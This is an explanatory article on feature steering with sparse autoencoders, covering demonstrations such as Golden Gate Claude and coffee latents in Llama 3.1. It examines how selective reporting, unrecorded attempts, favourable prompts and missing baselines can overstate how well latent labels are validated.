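# Cherry-picking and unreported failures in feature steering demonstrations

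## What a feature steering demonstration is and what it is meant to prove

Feature steering is a way of changing what a language model writes by altering numbers inside it while it runs. In a typical demonstration, interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, take one internal unit with a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" and force it to an unusually high value. They show that the model then begins to write about the bridge, and offer this change as evidence that the label is right.

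In the best-known case, in May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its Claude model with the bridge unit turned up. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the ability to find and alter such units "makes us more confident" that its researchers are beginning to understand how large language models work. How far that confidence is justified depends on where the unit's label came from and exactly what the experimenters changed.

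### Activations, latents and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long vector of numbers, called its activations. A single number in the vector rarely means anything on its own, because it helps represent many unrelated concepts. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular.

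A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to recover such directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the two steps are

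$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the encoder's learned weights, and *d*ᵢ is a direction in the model's activation space. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the size of the *f*ᵢ that pushes most of them to zero. The result approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary unit, with its activation value *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, is a latent. Many papers call it a "feature", which is where the term "feature steering" comes from.

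Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent in the reconstruction error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*.

Training doesn't attach a meaning to a latent. People assign one afterwards by running a large body of text through the model and looking at the passages where the latent is most active. For one latent in the largest dictionary, the top passages that Templeton and colleagues display all mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name. For another, the passages mention an underwater rail tunnel, an aqueduct, and a bridge that every train line has to cross, and the team called the latent "transit infrastructure".

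Nobody can read passages for millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) summarise the usual procedure in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. A model receives sample texts on which the latent activates and writes a short description. A model then uses that description to predict where the latent will activate in other texts, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations becomes the label's interpretability score. They point out that this procedure never examines the behaviour of the model that contains the latent. A label can therefore score perfectly even if the latent has no effect on that model's output.

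Text affects a latent through the encoder weights *w*ᵢ, and the latent affects the reconstruction through the direction *d*ᵢ. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as "discriminative" and the decoder as "generative". A label written from activating text describes what the encoder responds to, while steering works entirely through the decoder. Training links the two, because *d*ᵢ has to help reconstruct the vectors that activate the latent. But only an experiment on the model's output can show how later layers use *d*ᵢ.

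### Two ways to steer

The experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is clamping. At the chosen layer the researchers split the activation vector into reconstruction and error, *x* = *x̂* + *e*. They set one latent to a fixed value α, leave every other latent and the error as they were, add the parts up again and let the later layers run on the result. Jørgensen and Hansen write out the same steps as equations, and substituting one into another gives a simple form:

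$$x' = x + \bigl(\alpha - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i .$$

The reconstruction error drops out because whatever the SAE failed to capture passes to the later layers unchanged. The intervention therefore moves the activations only along *d*ᵢ. This requires adding the error back, which some implementations treat as optional. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), for example, describes passing the decoder's output to the next component, with or without the error. Without it, the later layers receive an imperfect copy of the activations even when no latent is clamped, so a change in the output may come from the reconstruction error. A fair baseline would then be the model running through the SAE with nothing clamped.

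The other operation skips the encoder and simply adds a multiple of the latent's direction, scaled here to unit length:

$$x' = x + c\, \frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert} .$$

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) steers this way, as does *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods that notes the difference from clamping. Where the latent is inactive, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is zero and the two operations are equivalent for a suitable *c*. They differ where the latent is already active, as it may well be once the model has started writing about the bridge. Clamping then holds the latent at α, whereas addition adds *c* to its existing value.

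The strength is how far the experimenter pushes the latent, and papers express it on different scales. Templeton and colleagues give it as a multiple of the latent's highest activation in the SAE's training data, so "10×" means α is ten times that maximum. They clamp the latent at every token position, in both the prompt and the reply. Experimenters can also use negative values, which the encoder never produces, to push the activations in the opposite direction along *d*ᵢ.

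### The demonstrations in *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Anthropic published the paper on the web in May 2024, and it has also been on arXiv since May 2026. Most of its steering results are paired outputs, one from the ordinary model and one from the same model with a single latent clamped. The table lists the cases later writers cite most readily, along with the code example the team examined in most depth.

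| Label | Clamped to | Prompt | Ordinary output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | A question about the model's physical form | It has none, being an AI model | It is the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5× | The best way to a grocery store down the street, in brief | Walk | Walk across the bridge |
| Code error | 3× | A correct Python function that adds two numbers | No error | An invented error message |
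| Code error | −5× | The same function with a misspelt variable | An error message | The result the code would give without the misspelling |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | A user claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" | A correction: the saying is old | Lavish praise of the user as "an unmatched genius" |

Before steering the code error latent, the researchers tested what activates it. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python and to similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid input. The researchers state that these tests show only what activates the latent, so they used clamping to find out whether it had any effect. Beyond the results in the table, when they clamped the latent to a large negative value and added one more Python input marker to the end of the prompt, the model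 rewrote the function with the spelling corrected.

The paper steers many other latents. With an "addition" latent at 5×, the model gave 3 as the return value of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With a "scam emails" latent at 10×, it drafted a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. The steering strengths range from 2× for a latent about inner conflict to 20× for one about hatred and slurs.

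All the values in the table lie outside the range the latents reach in ordinary text. The team reports that interesting results typically require such values, and suspects this is because they change one latent at a time when several related ones would normally be active together. At around 100× the model tends to break down and may repeat one token indefinitely. The demonstrations therefore show the effect of pushing a direction well past its natural level. A different set of experiments in the paper comes closer to testing what latents do at ordinary levels. In these, the team set naturally active latents to zero and measured the change in the predicted next token. They call one of those examples, about the basketball player Kobe Bryant, "somewhat cherry-picked".

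### The inference and its force

Templeton and colleagues cite the steering results as "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses its latents. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, goes a little further, stating that the changes in behaviour validate a causal role for the latents, which are therefore "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world.

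Researchers rely this heavily on steering because they have little else to check a label against. Wu and colleagues observe that no ground-truth set of features exists. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a standard protocol in which researchers label a latent from its top-activating texts and then validate the label by steering that one latent at one typical strength. Jørgensen and Hansen write that successful steering would confirm what one may consider the "ground truth" label.

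The argument is strong. Whoever labelled the bridge latent had seen only passages in which it was active, yet the label still predicted what happened when the steering experiment activated it in conversations where it would have been inactive. The steering prompts were also generally formatted as exchanges between a human and an assistant, like those on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, while the SAE's training data and the text used for labelling contained no such exchanges. If the latent had merely accompanied mentions of the bridge and had no effect on later layers, steering would not have changed the answers.

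One can put the same point in terms of odds. Write *R* for "the label is right" and *O* for the observed output. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid O)}{P(\text{not } R \mid O)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(O \mid R)}{P(O \mid \text{not } R)} .$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the output favours the label. It is very large for the Golden Gate latent, because under almost any wrong label the model would be unlikely to introduce itself as that bridge. The transit result is weaker because a single mention of a bridge in advice about walking somewhere is consistent with quite a few other labels. The label "transit infrastructure" is also so broad that it would have passed equally well if the output had mentioned a tunnel or a ferry.

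The calculation assumes that the experimenters chose the latent, the prompt and the strength before seeing the output. If they tried many combinations and kept one that worked, they become more likely to have a success to show even when the label is wrong, and the fraction shrinks towards one.

### The authors' own limits

*Scaling Monosemanticity* bases its opening case on four latents: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. It states openly that these were chosen for their straightforward interpretations, to make the automated scoring more reliable, and that they do not represent the dictionary as a whole. Its stated aim at that point is only to show that interpretable latents exist. It also acknowledges that the example of the rewritten function is "somewhat delicate" and sensitive to details of the prompt, but argues that the fact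 that it occurs at all points to a deep connection between the latent and the model's understanding of bugs.

The paper uses random sampling to assess how typical such latents are. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents and 100 randomly chosen neurons (the model's own units), then used them to predict activations on text it had not seen. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. The latents also scored higher in a second comparison, which rated how specifically each unit responds to its supposed subject. Both measures concern the text that activates a latent. The paper reports no steering of those 100 latents or any other random sample, and it gives no count of latents that the team steered without getting the expected effect.

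Selection also affects a comparison in the appendix between steering with latents and steering with vectors built from a few example texts. The team built each vector by subtracting the average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They started with seven cases in which steering with the latent had already succeeded. The example-based vector worked about as well in two of them and did not work in the other five. Because the team included only cases where the latent had succeeded, the comparison could not show a case where the vector worked and the latent failed. The team describes the comparison as qualitative and leaves a rigorous one to later work.

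They list several ways they might be misled. One is that some latents could affect the output differently from what their activating text would suggest, though they add that they had seen no evidence of this. The natural way to look for it would have been to steer a random sample of latents. Two years later, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen reviewed the research since then and treated it as established that labels derived from activations can fail a causal test.

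### Three claims that one demonstration can seem to support

The most modest claim is that some latents steer as labelled, meaning that they pass a stated test that the output changes as the label predicts and stays coherent. A single clean case is enough to prove this, even if it was chosen by hand. The Golden Gate result supports the claim about as well as any example could, and Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect on another model, Llama 3.1, though they doubt how far it generalises.

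A stronger claim is that the label on this latent is right. To support that claim, a successful demonstration has to be evidence against rival labels as well as against no effect at all, and several rivals may fit the same output. Suppose the proper label for the code error latent were "an error message comes next". That would explain the invented error at 3× and the normal result at −5×, and it would also fit much of the activating text, since error messages follow bugs. The rewritten function is the clearest evidence against this shallower reading, because it isn't obvious why predicting no error message would lead the model to correct the spelling. But that result depended on the details of the prompt. The original label may still be the better one, but the evidence that separates it from its nearest rival is much weaker than the full set of demonstrations makes it look.

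The most ambitious claim is that most labels are right. The wording in the sources can easily imply this. For example, "our interpretations of features line up with how they are used by the model" is not qualified by "some" or "most". The claim concerns a base rate, the share of latents in a defined population that steer as labelled, and hand-picked successes are almost no evidence about it. The largest of the three dictionaries has about 12 million latents that are ever active. If only one in a thousand of them steered as labelled, there would still be 12,000 successes to choose from. By contrast, 20 successes among 20 latents drawn at random would put the share above 86 percent with 95 percent confidence.

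## How latents are chosen for display

Researchers often begin a steering demonstration by looking through a list of labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts SAEs whose latents already have machine-written labels, and a researcher can search these for a concept that will be easy to spot in the output. Ronge and colleagues, who used the site to test Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1, found more than 150 latents with "coffee" in the label, any of which could have been presented as the coffee latent in a figure.

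The researchers wanted a counterpart to Anthropic's bridge latent, so they looked for a latent with a clear-cut meaning and a "normal" pattern of activation, and excluded those representing feelings or judgements. They also kept to the middle layers, where they had found steering most stable. These criteria are sensible for reproducing a good case, and the paper states them openly, but they make the chosen latent unlikely to be typical. For example, one latent in layer 15 has the label "references to systems, mechanisms, or structures related to regulatory or operational frameworks". It is unlikely to appear in a figure, because it's hard to say what output the label predicts.

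A selected group of latents can differ a good deal from a random sample of the same dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on a small model, Pythia-70M, and asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of individual latents from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen latents averaged 52.8. The 30 latents with the largest estimated effect on a grammar task averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest estimated effect on guessing a person's profession from a biography averaged 81.5. The team chose both groups for their effect on a task, not for their interpretability. Picking latents because their labels look clear would probably produce a larger gap. The ratings do not measure how well the latents work for steering.

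The search often turns up several latents with nearly the same label, and the experimenter can try them all. Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 has five coffee latents, and Ronge and colleagues print the output for each one on the prompt "My favorite drink is", which the ordinary model completes with a margarita. Three of the five change the answer to coffee at strength 2, and four do at strength 5. The exception, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", produces cold water at strength 5 and wine at 10. Readers can work out these counts only because the appendix shows every attempt. If a paper printed only one success, they could not tell whether the other four latents had worked.

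Choosing a latent by its label narrows the population that the result describes, but the test can still fail. If an experimenter instead keeps a latent because it steered well, no failure can appear in the paper. This can happen without any intention to mislead. An experimenter who sees no visible effect from a latent may naturally suppose that its label was poor or that a neighbouring latent is the right one, and try another. The experimenter may then think of the failures as part of the search and count only the first success as the experiment.

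Searching existing labels also hides concepts that have no latent in the dictionary. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 online critique, asks whether SAEs can find "called-shot" features, latents for concepts that someone names before looking. A demonstration that starts from the available labels cannot test this, because it doesn't count the concepts that are missing.

### What four successes are worth

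We can calculate how much the unreported attempts matter. Suppose a paper shows four latents from a dictionary, and all four steer as labelled. One hypothesis is that 80 percent of the dictionary's latents steer as labelled, and another is that only 5 percent do.

If the team drew exactly four latents at random and reported all of them, the probability of four successes is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 under the first hypothesis and 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625 under the second. The ratio is

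$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.05^4} = 16^4 = 65{,}536 .$$

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the better dictionary by 16. A reader who started with even odds would end up more than 99.99 percent sure of it.

Now suppose the team tried 100 latents, picked four that worked and left out the rest. The paper would look exactly the same whenever at least four of the 100 succeeded, so that is the event whose probability matters. Writing *K* for the number of successes and *p* for the base rate,

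$$\frac{P(K \ge 4 \mid p = 0.8)}{P(K \ge 4 \mid p = 0.05)} = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{100-k}}{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{100-k}} \approx \frac{1.000}{0.742} \approx 1.35 .$$

Under the 5 percent hypothesis, the team should expect five successes in 100 attempts and has about a 75 percent chance of getting at least four. Having four good examples to show is therefore unsurprising under either hypothesis. A reader who started with even odds should now assign a probability of only 57 percent to the better dictionary.

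The evidence drains away well before the hundredth attempt:

| Latents tried, four successes shown | Odds favouring an 80% base rate over 5% |
|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 to 1 |
| 10 | about 970 to 1 |
| 20 | about 63 to 1 |
| 50 | about 4.2 to 1 |
| 100 | about 1.35 to 1 |
| 200 | about 1.01 to 1 |

Testing 100 latents is a much better experiment than testing four, but the evidence here is weak because the team didn't report how the other 96 turned out. If it had reported that exactly four of the 100 worked, the result would favour the 5 percent hypothesis by about 10⁶⁰ to 1. If it had reported 80 successes, the result would favour the rival hypothesis just as overwhelmingly. The four printed examples are consistent with either result.

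Readers usually don't know how many latents a team tried, and even a slight suspicion of selection greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader is 99 percent confident that the four latents were a complete random sample, and allows a 1 percent chance that the team tried 100. The odds then fall from 65,536 to about 56. Under a 5 percent base rate, four random draws are so unlikely to all succeed that nearly all the probability of seeing such a paper comes from the 1 percent chance that the team tried 100.

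The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that every latent has the same independent chance of success, and it ignores how impressive the four examples are. The best four of 80 successes should be more striking than the best four of five, so a very striking set is some evidence that there were many successes. But to use that evidence, readers would need to know what an ordinary success looks like, and they can't learn that from papers that show only their best cases.

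### Coffee, coffins and Morocco

Ronge and colleagues examined the latents around a showcase latent. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs that covers each of the model's 32 layers. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, for a total of about a million. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the labels. The team generated 70 tokens per prompt with a fixed random seed. They multiplied the latent's direction directly by the steering strength, so a strength of 2 is not comparable with "2×" in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

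The showcase latent, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", works well. It activates on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it doesn't activate on "portafilter" or "crema". Across four sets of sentences, its activation rises with relevance to coffee. At steering strength −2, the model completes a prompt about a Swedish breakfast product from Brazil with something "100% natural" that has vitamins and protein, instead of Arabica coffee.

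Three more latents passed, at strengths between 5 and 15. One, labelled for regret and sadness, made the model complete "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". Another filled a description of photosynthesis with "would have", and a third turned the same description into a lettered list of pigments. Including the coffee latent, there were four successes, which is enough for a persuasive figure.

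The paper then describes latents whose labels are just as easy to read but don't match the latents' behaviour. The table compares some of these results with the showcase.

| Label | Strength | Prompt | Ordinary output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | 2 | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee |
| References to coffee | 10 | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee |
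| References to coffee | −20 | Five people at a funeral lowered the … | Coffin | Casket |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 10 | A country in North Africa | Algeria | Morocco |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | 15 | "My day starts" | With coffee and the news | In the morning, with "morning" three times |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | −10 | Camera settings change the … | Exposure of the image | Way a picture looks |

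The "references to coffee" latent, in layer 29, activates on the token "coff", which occurs in "coffin". It does not activate on the team's sample passage about baristas and espresso, because Llama's vocabulary has a separate token for the whole word "coffee". Yet steering with it at strength 10 produces a fluent paragraph about drinking coffee. A paper that showed only this result would have presented the label as confirmed. The label "words beginning with coff" predicts the coffee paragraph equally well and, unlike the original label, also predicts the change from "coffin" to "casket".

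The "Morocco" latent follows the same pattern. It steers as labelled on the question about North Africa, but it also activates on "mor" in words such as "morsel" and "morals", and on a neutral prompt it produces "morning" and no mention of Morocco. That output is modest evidence on its own, because "morning" is a likely word after "My day starts" anyway. It is stronger evidence when combined with the activations, which show the latent responding to the letters in several unrelated words.

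The steering prompts for the "exposure" latent test one meaning that its label covers and one that it doesn't. At −10, advice about chemical experiments no longer mentions protective glasses, which fits a label about hazards. But the word "exposure" also disappears from a sentence about photography. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the latent may combine several concepts, the label may be wrong, or the steering itself may have failed. The photography result favours the second explanation, because a latent for the word "exposure" in any sense would explain it without further assumptions.

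The human raters in the study by Marks and colleagues often described latents by subject matter, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. Language models that write labels do sometimes notice spelling patterns, though. Ronge and colleagues' list of coffee latents includes one in layer 1 that o4-mini labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins".

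A label can also be wrong when no other simple description fits the latent. When the team steered a latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model's example of a bird changed from the hummingbird to the American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10. A latent labelled for climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens, whatever the text was about. Someone searching the labels for a climate demonstration would find this latent and couldn't tell from its label that it was so unspecific.

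### Labels that do not tell latents apart

Labels can guide the choice of latent only if latents with different labels behave differently. Ronge and colleagues tested this on the five coffee latents in layer 18. For each label, they wrote ten terms that should fit it best, such as "Barista" and "Latte art" for the latent about café culture, and measured how strongly all five latents responded to each list. If the labels were informative, each list should have most strongly activated the latent it was written for.

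That happened for two of the five lists. The terms for "coffee and its cultural significance" activated the general coffee latent almost four times as strongly as the latent they were written for. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels cannot distinguish between the five latents.

The test was poorly suited to at least one of the five latents. The wine-and-coffee latent activates mainly on words that follow phrases such as "cup of" or "drank", but the lists contained isolated terms. In context, it responds to "cup of poison" as well as "cup of coffee", so a fairer test would have exposed a different fault in its label. The authors also wrote the lists themselves, and ten terms per label is a small sample. The result is good evidence that a researcher can't choose among these five latents by reading their labels, but weaker evidence that the latents do the same thing.

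The reverse problem is that several latents can share one label. The paper reports three latents, in layers 6, 19 and 29, all labeled "references to coffee". At strength 5, the layer 6 latent reduces the output to a string of "coffee", the layer 19 latent produces a sensible paragraph about coffee, and the layer 29 latent leaves the margarita in place. At high enough strengths, all three make the model write about coffee on this prompt, so much of the contrast is in the strength each one needs. The same strength may also not be an equally large intervention in every layer, since the team found that coffee latents reach higher activations deeper in the network. Only the layer 29 latent clearly differs in meaning, as its effect on "coffin" shows.

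In the paper's own list, the showcase latent shares its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", with latents in layers 7 and 23, and shared labels are more common than these three suggest. If a paper reports only that "the coffee latent" steers well, readers can't tell which latent was steered or how many others with the same label the experimenter tried first. The layer and index number would identify the latent, but readers would still need a count of attempts.

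### How far the counterexamples go

Ronge and colleagues chose their failures by hand too. They say they lacked the resources to be exhaustive "or even properly representative", and they do not report how many latents they examined before choosing the ones they describe. Their selected failures, like the four selected successes, are therefore weak evidence of how often steering works. If 99.9 percent of the million or so latents in Llama Scope steered as labelled, about a thousand would still fail.

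The team relies on examples on the grounds that a method meant for safety-critical use should not have faults that are easy to detect. A few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that labels are dependable in general, but they don't show whether 5 percent or 80 percent of latents fail. The team found failures easily, which suggests that they are not extremely rare, but nobody can estimate the rate from this without a record of the search. Estimating it requires studies that steer larger sets of latents.

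Anthropic's largest dictionary was also roughly a thousand times the size of a single Llama Scope SAE, and a different model wrote the labels. Templeton and colleagues found that latents tend to split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows. This might make faults such as merging several senses of "exposure" less common in Anthropic's dictionary, but it might not. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Sonnet's internals, and they treat their results as indicative, assuming that different models learn broadly similar features.

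### The charge of selective presentation

Ronge and colleagues argue from these cases that presentations of SAE results tend to feature the most successful latents and leave the proportion of poor ones unclear. They say companies should meet a higher standard of reporting when outsiders cannot audit the model, as with Claude.

Criticism of cherry-picking in interpretability research predates SAE steering. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for interpreting neural networks, called the practice "harmful and pervasive". They warned that it may lead readers to overestimate a technique, and researchers to favour techniques that work on simple cases but fail on complex ones. They recommended evaluating methods on tasks drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. The second problem is plausible in steering, because a latent for a concrete noun such as "coffee"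 makes a better demonstration than one for an abstract process whose effect on a short reply would be hard to recognise.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for counterparts to 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed from the smallest of its SAE dictionaries for Claude. It found seven among the latents listed from the largest dictionary, and inferred that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, so a latent missing from the list might still exist in the dictionary. The reply granted that this was plausible but asked how Anthropic had found the listed latents, since neatly matched pairs, such as criticism of left-wing and of right-wing politics, didn't look like the product of random checking. Without an account of the search, readers can't tell whether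 the unmatched latents are missing from the largest dictionary or were just not listed.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in the research agenda *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that evaluation on tasks that are not cherry-picked "remains relatively uncommon". When researchers had tried it, existing techniques had not proved consistently useful. This finding is broader than a claim about labels, because an accurately labelled latent may still be a poor tool for a practical task.

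Another reported sign of changing attitudes is not reliable evidence of how the field's standards changed. Ronge and colleagues write that Marks and colleagues at first claimed demonstrations on "non-cherry-picked tasks of practical value" and removed the phrase in a 2025 update. The phrase is not in the abstract, introduction, experiments or conclusion of the 2024 text. In the abstract, Marks and colleagues say only that their method's circuits are "useful for downstream tasks", and in the limitations section they concede that much of the evaluation is qualitative.

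The main criticism, which doesn't depend on that anecdote or on anyone's motives, is that readers don't know how many examples a team tried, even when the team is as open about selecting them as Templeton and colleagues were. Four successes would be strong evidence for a high base rate if they came from ten attempts, but almost none if they came from 100, and readers can't tell which from a statement that the examples were selected.

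## How prompts, repeated samples and judges favour success

A team that picks one latent in advance and tries no others still has to write a prompt, decide how many completions to generate, and choose a person or a model to judge whether the effect appeared. Any of these choices can exaggerate a weak effect or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Prompts that already lean towards the concept

Almost any continuation of the prompt "My favorite drink is" will name a drink, and coffee is one of the most common. Steering with the coffee latent therefore only has to make coffee more likely than a few other drinks. Ronge and colleagues got a margarita without steering, but that was a single random sample, and another might have produced coffee.

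Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a simple model of how much the starting point matters. If *p* is the probability that the unsteered model shows a concept and *p*′ the probability under steering at strength *m*, then

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + a\,m ,$$

where *a* is a constant fitted to the data. In other words, a given push multiplies the odds by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose the factor is 16. On a prompt where the concept already has a 20 percent chance, steering raises it to 80 percent. On a prompt where it has a 0.1 percent chance, the same push raises it to 1.6 percent. The first prompt makes a good figure and the second looks like a failure, although the intervention was identical.

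They tested the model with steering vectors, directions computed from contrasting example texts rather than taken from an SAE's dictionary. The task was to answer yes or no to statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. They leave SAE latents to future work. The relationship also fails at large strengths, so it may not hold at the extreme values used in many SAE demonstrations.

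The same model applies to long conversations. Earlier exchanges that fit the concept also add to the log-odds, by an amount that grows less than proportionally with the number of exchanges. If a conversation is already full of coffee, the latent has to add less to produce more talk of it. By the same reasoning, a long conversation about tax returns should lower the log-odds, although Bigelow and colleagues only tested examples that favoured the persona. A one-line prompt contains no such opposing evidence. The language model's own words also become part of the context, so once "coffee" has appeared, a fluent paragraph about coffee is probably not much more evidence of successful steering than the first word.

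In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) measured how steering weakens as prompts become less related to the target word. They built steering vectors for 15 nouns, including "bank" and "clinic", and applied them all to Llama 3.1 at the same strength. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 2 how clearly each continuation shifted to the target word. The ratings averaged 1.28 on prompts that already called for the word, such as one about depositing a paycheck, 0.66 on prompts that called for a related word such as "treasury", and 0.18 on unrelated prompts.

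Wang and colleagues picked the first group of prompts because the unsteered model gave the target word in at least three of five samples. Their table of scores has no row for the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much of the 1.28 comes from steering. A cruder vector scored only 0.43 on the same prompts, which suggests that the choice of vector matters, but the cruder one may have spoiled answers that were already right. They welcomed the 0.18 score because they wanted a vector that leaves unrelated text alone. The same score would be a failure in a demonstration like Golden Gate Claude, where the bridge is supposed to turn up in any conversation.

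Prompts far from the concept are therefore better evidence of steering. Anthropic asked the model about its physical form, which has nothing to do with bridges. Ronge and colleagues also used some demanding prompts, such as "The best thing that ever happened to me was". This opening strongly suggests a happy ending, so a sorrowful one is better evidence than it would be after "The saddest day of my life was". Factual prompts, such as the opening of a description of photosynthesis, are similarly demanding because they already fix the subject.

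Suppressing a concept can only stop the model from mentioning something it would otherwise have mentioned. With a latent labelled for weight loss and body shaping steered at strength −10, the completion of "My goal for this year is" changed from getting back in shape to reading 50 books. The change fits the label, but reading more is a common resolution, and the unsteered model might have produced it in another sample.

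### Measuring the baseline

The remedy is to run the unsteered model many times on the same prompts, with the same settings and judge, and record how often the concept appears. This share is the baseline concept rate, *p*₀, and the share under steering is *p*₁. A single steered success is *p*₁/*p*₀ times as likely if the latent promotes the concept as it is if the latent does nothing, and this ratio cannot exceed 1/*p*₀. If coffee appears in 30 percent of unsteered completions, the ratio is at most 3.3. If it appears in one in a thousand, the ratio could be as high as 1,000.

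In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) counted an SAE latent as steerable only if steering it raised the share of refusals on 100 fixed prompts by at least 10 percentage points over the unsteered model.

Other teams remove the easy prompts. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and dropped every pair in which the unsteered output already passed their judge. This catches obvious cases, such as steering towards an academic tone when the prompt asks for a summary of an academic paper. But their 1.42 million outputs amount to only one per combination of model, method, prompt, concept and strength. If they also checked only one unsteered output per pair, a pair whose unsteered outputs pass 40 percent of the time had a 60 percent chance of staying in the test. Recording how often each pair passes without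 steering is safer than filtering pairs out.

### Tennis, soccer and the American robin

An example from Ronge and colleagues' replication shows how hard it is to interpret a steered output without a baseline. They steered with a latent labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms", the only tennis latent in its layer. On the prompt "My favorite sport is", the unsteered model wrote about baseball. At steering strength 1, it wrote about soccer, then basketball, and never mentioned tennis. At strength 2, it chose tennis and praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer, then added that it also liked golf, swimming and skiing.

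Ronge and colleagues suggest that the label may be inadequate or that steering sometimes works in unexpected, indirect ways. Chance could also explain the soccer result. Any small change to the probabilities can alter which token is randomly sampled, and soccer is a likely answer even without steering. Steering may have made tennis more probable even though soccer was sampled. A hundred unsteered completions would show how often soccer comes up on its own, and the model's next-token probabilities would show directly whether tennis had become more likely. Without either, the soccer result is weak evidence against the label, and the tennis result is only modest evidence for it because the prompt had already narrowed the answer to a sport.

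The other case is the pigeon latent, which changed the answer to "An example for a bird is" from the hummingbird to the American robin. Ronge and colleagues had expected pigeons and count this as a surprise, though the label also covers "airborne topics", which could include a robin. At strength 5 the text mentions the robin's ability to fly long distances, and at strength 10 it gives a wingspan and a record speed of 140 miles per hour. It also gives a weight of 465 grams, about six times that of a real robin and closer to a pigeon's. Someone hoping to confirm the label could count all these details as evidence, but if the label is read that generously, the unsteered answer also fits it, because hummingbirds fly too.

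### How much the effect varies between prompts

Most measurements of this variation come from steering vectors. The main early study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. For each question, it measured how quickly the model's preference moved towards the intended answer as the steering strength increased. This rate varied widely within every set, and in several sets the preference moved away from the intended answer on nearly half of the questions.

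Part of the variation came from whether the intended answer was option A or option B, rather than from the concept. Some vectors worked better with A and others with B, even though the team had balanced the two when building the vectors. A demonstration on one question would not show this variation at all, and an average would also hide it, since the mean effect can be positive even when steering moves the answers to a large minority of questions in the wrong direction.

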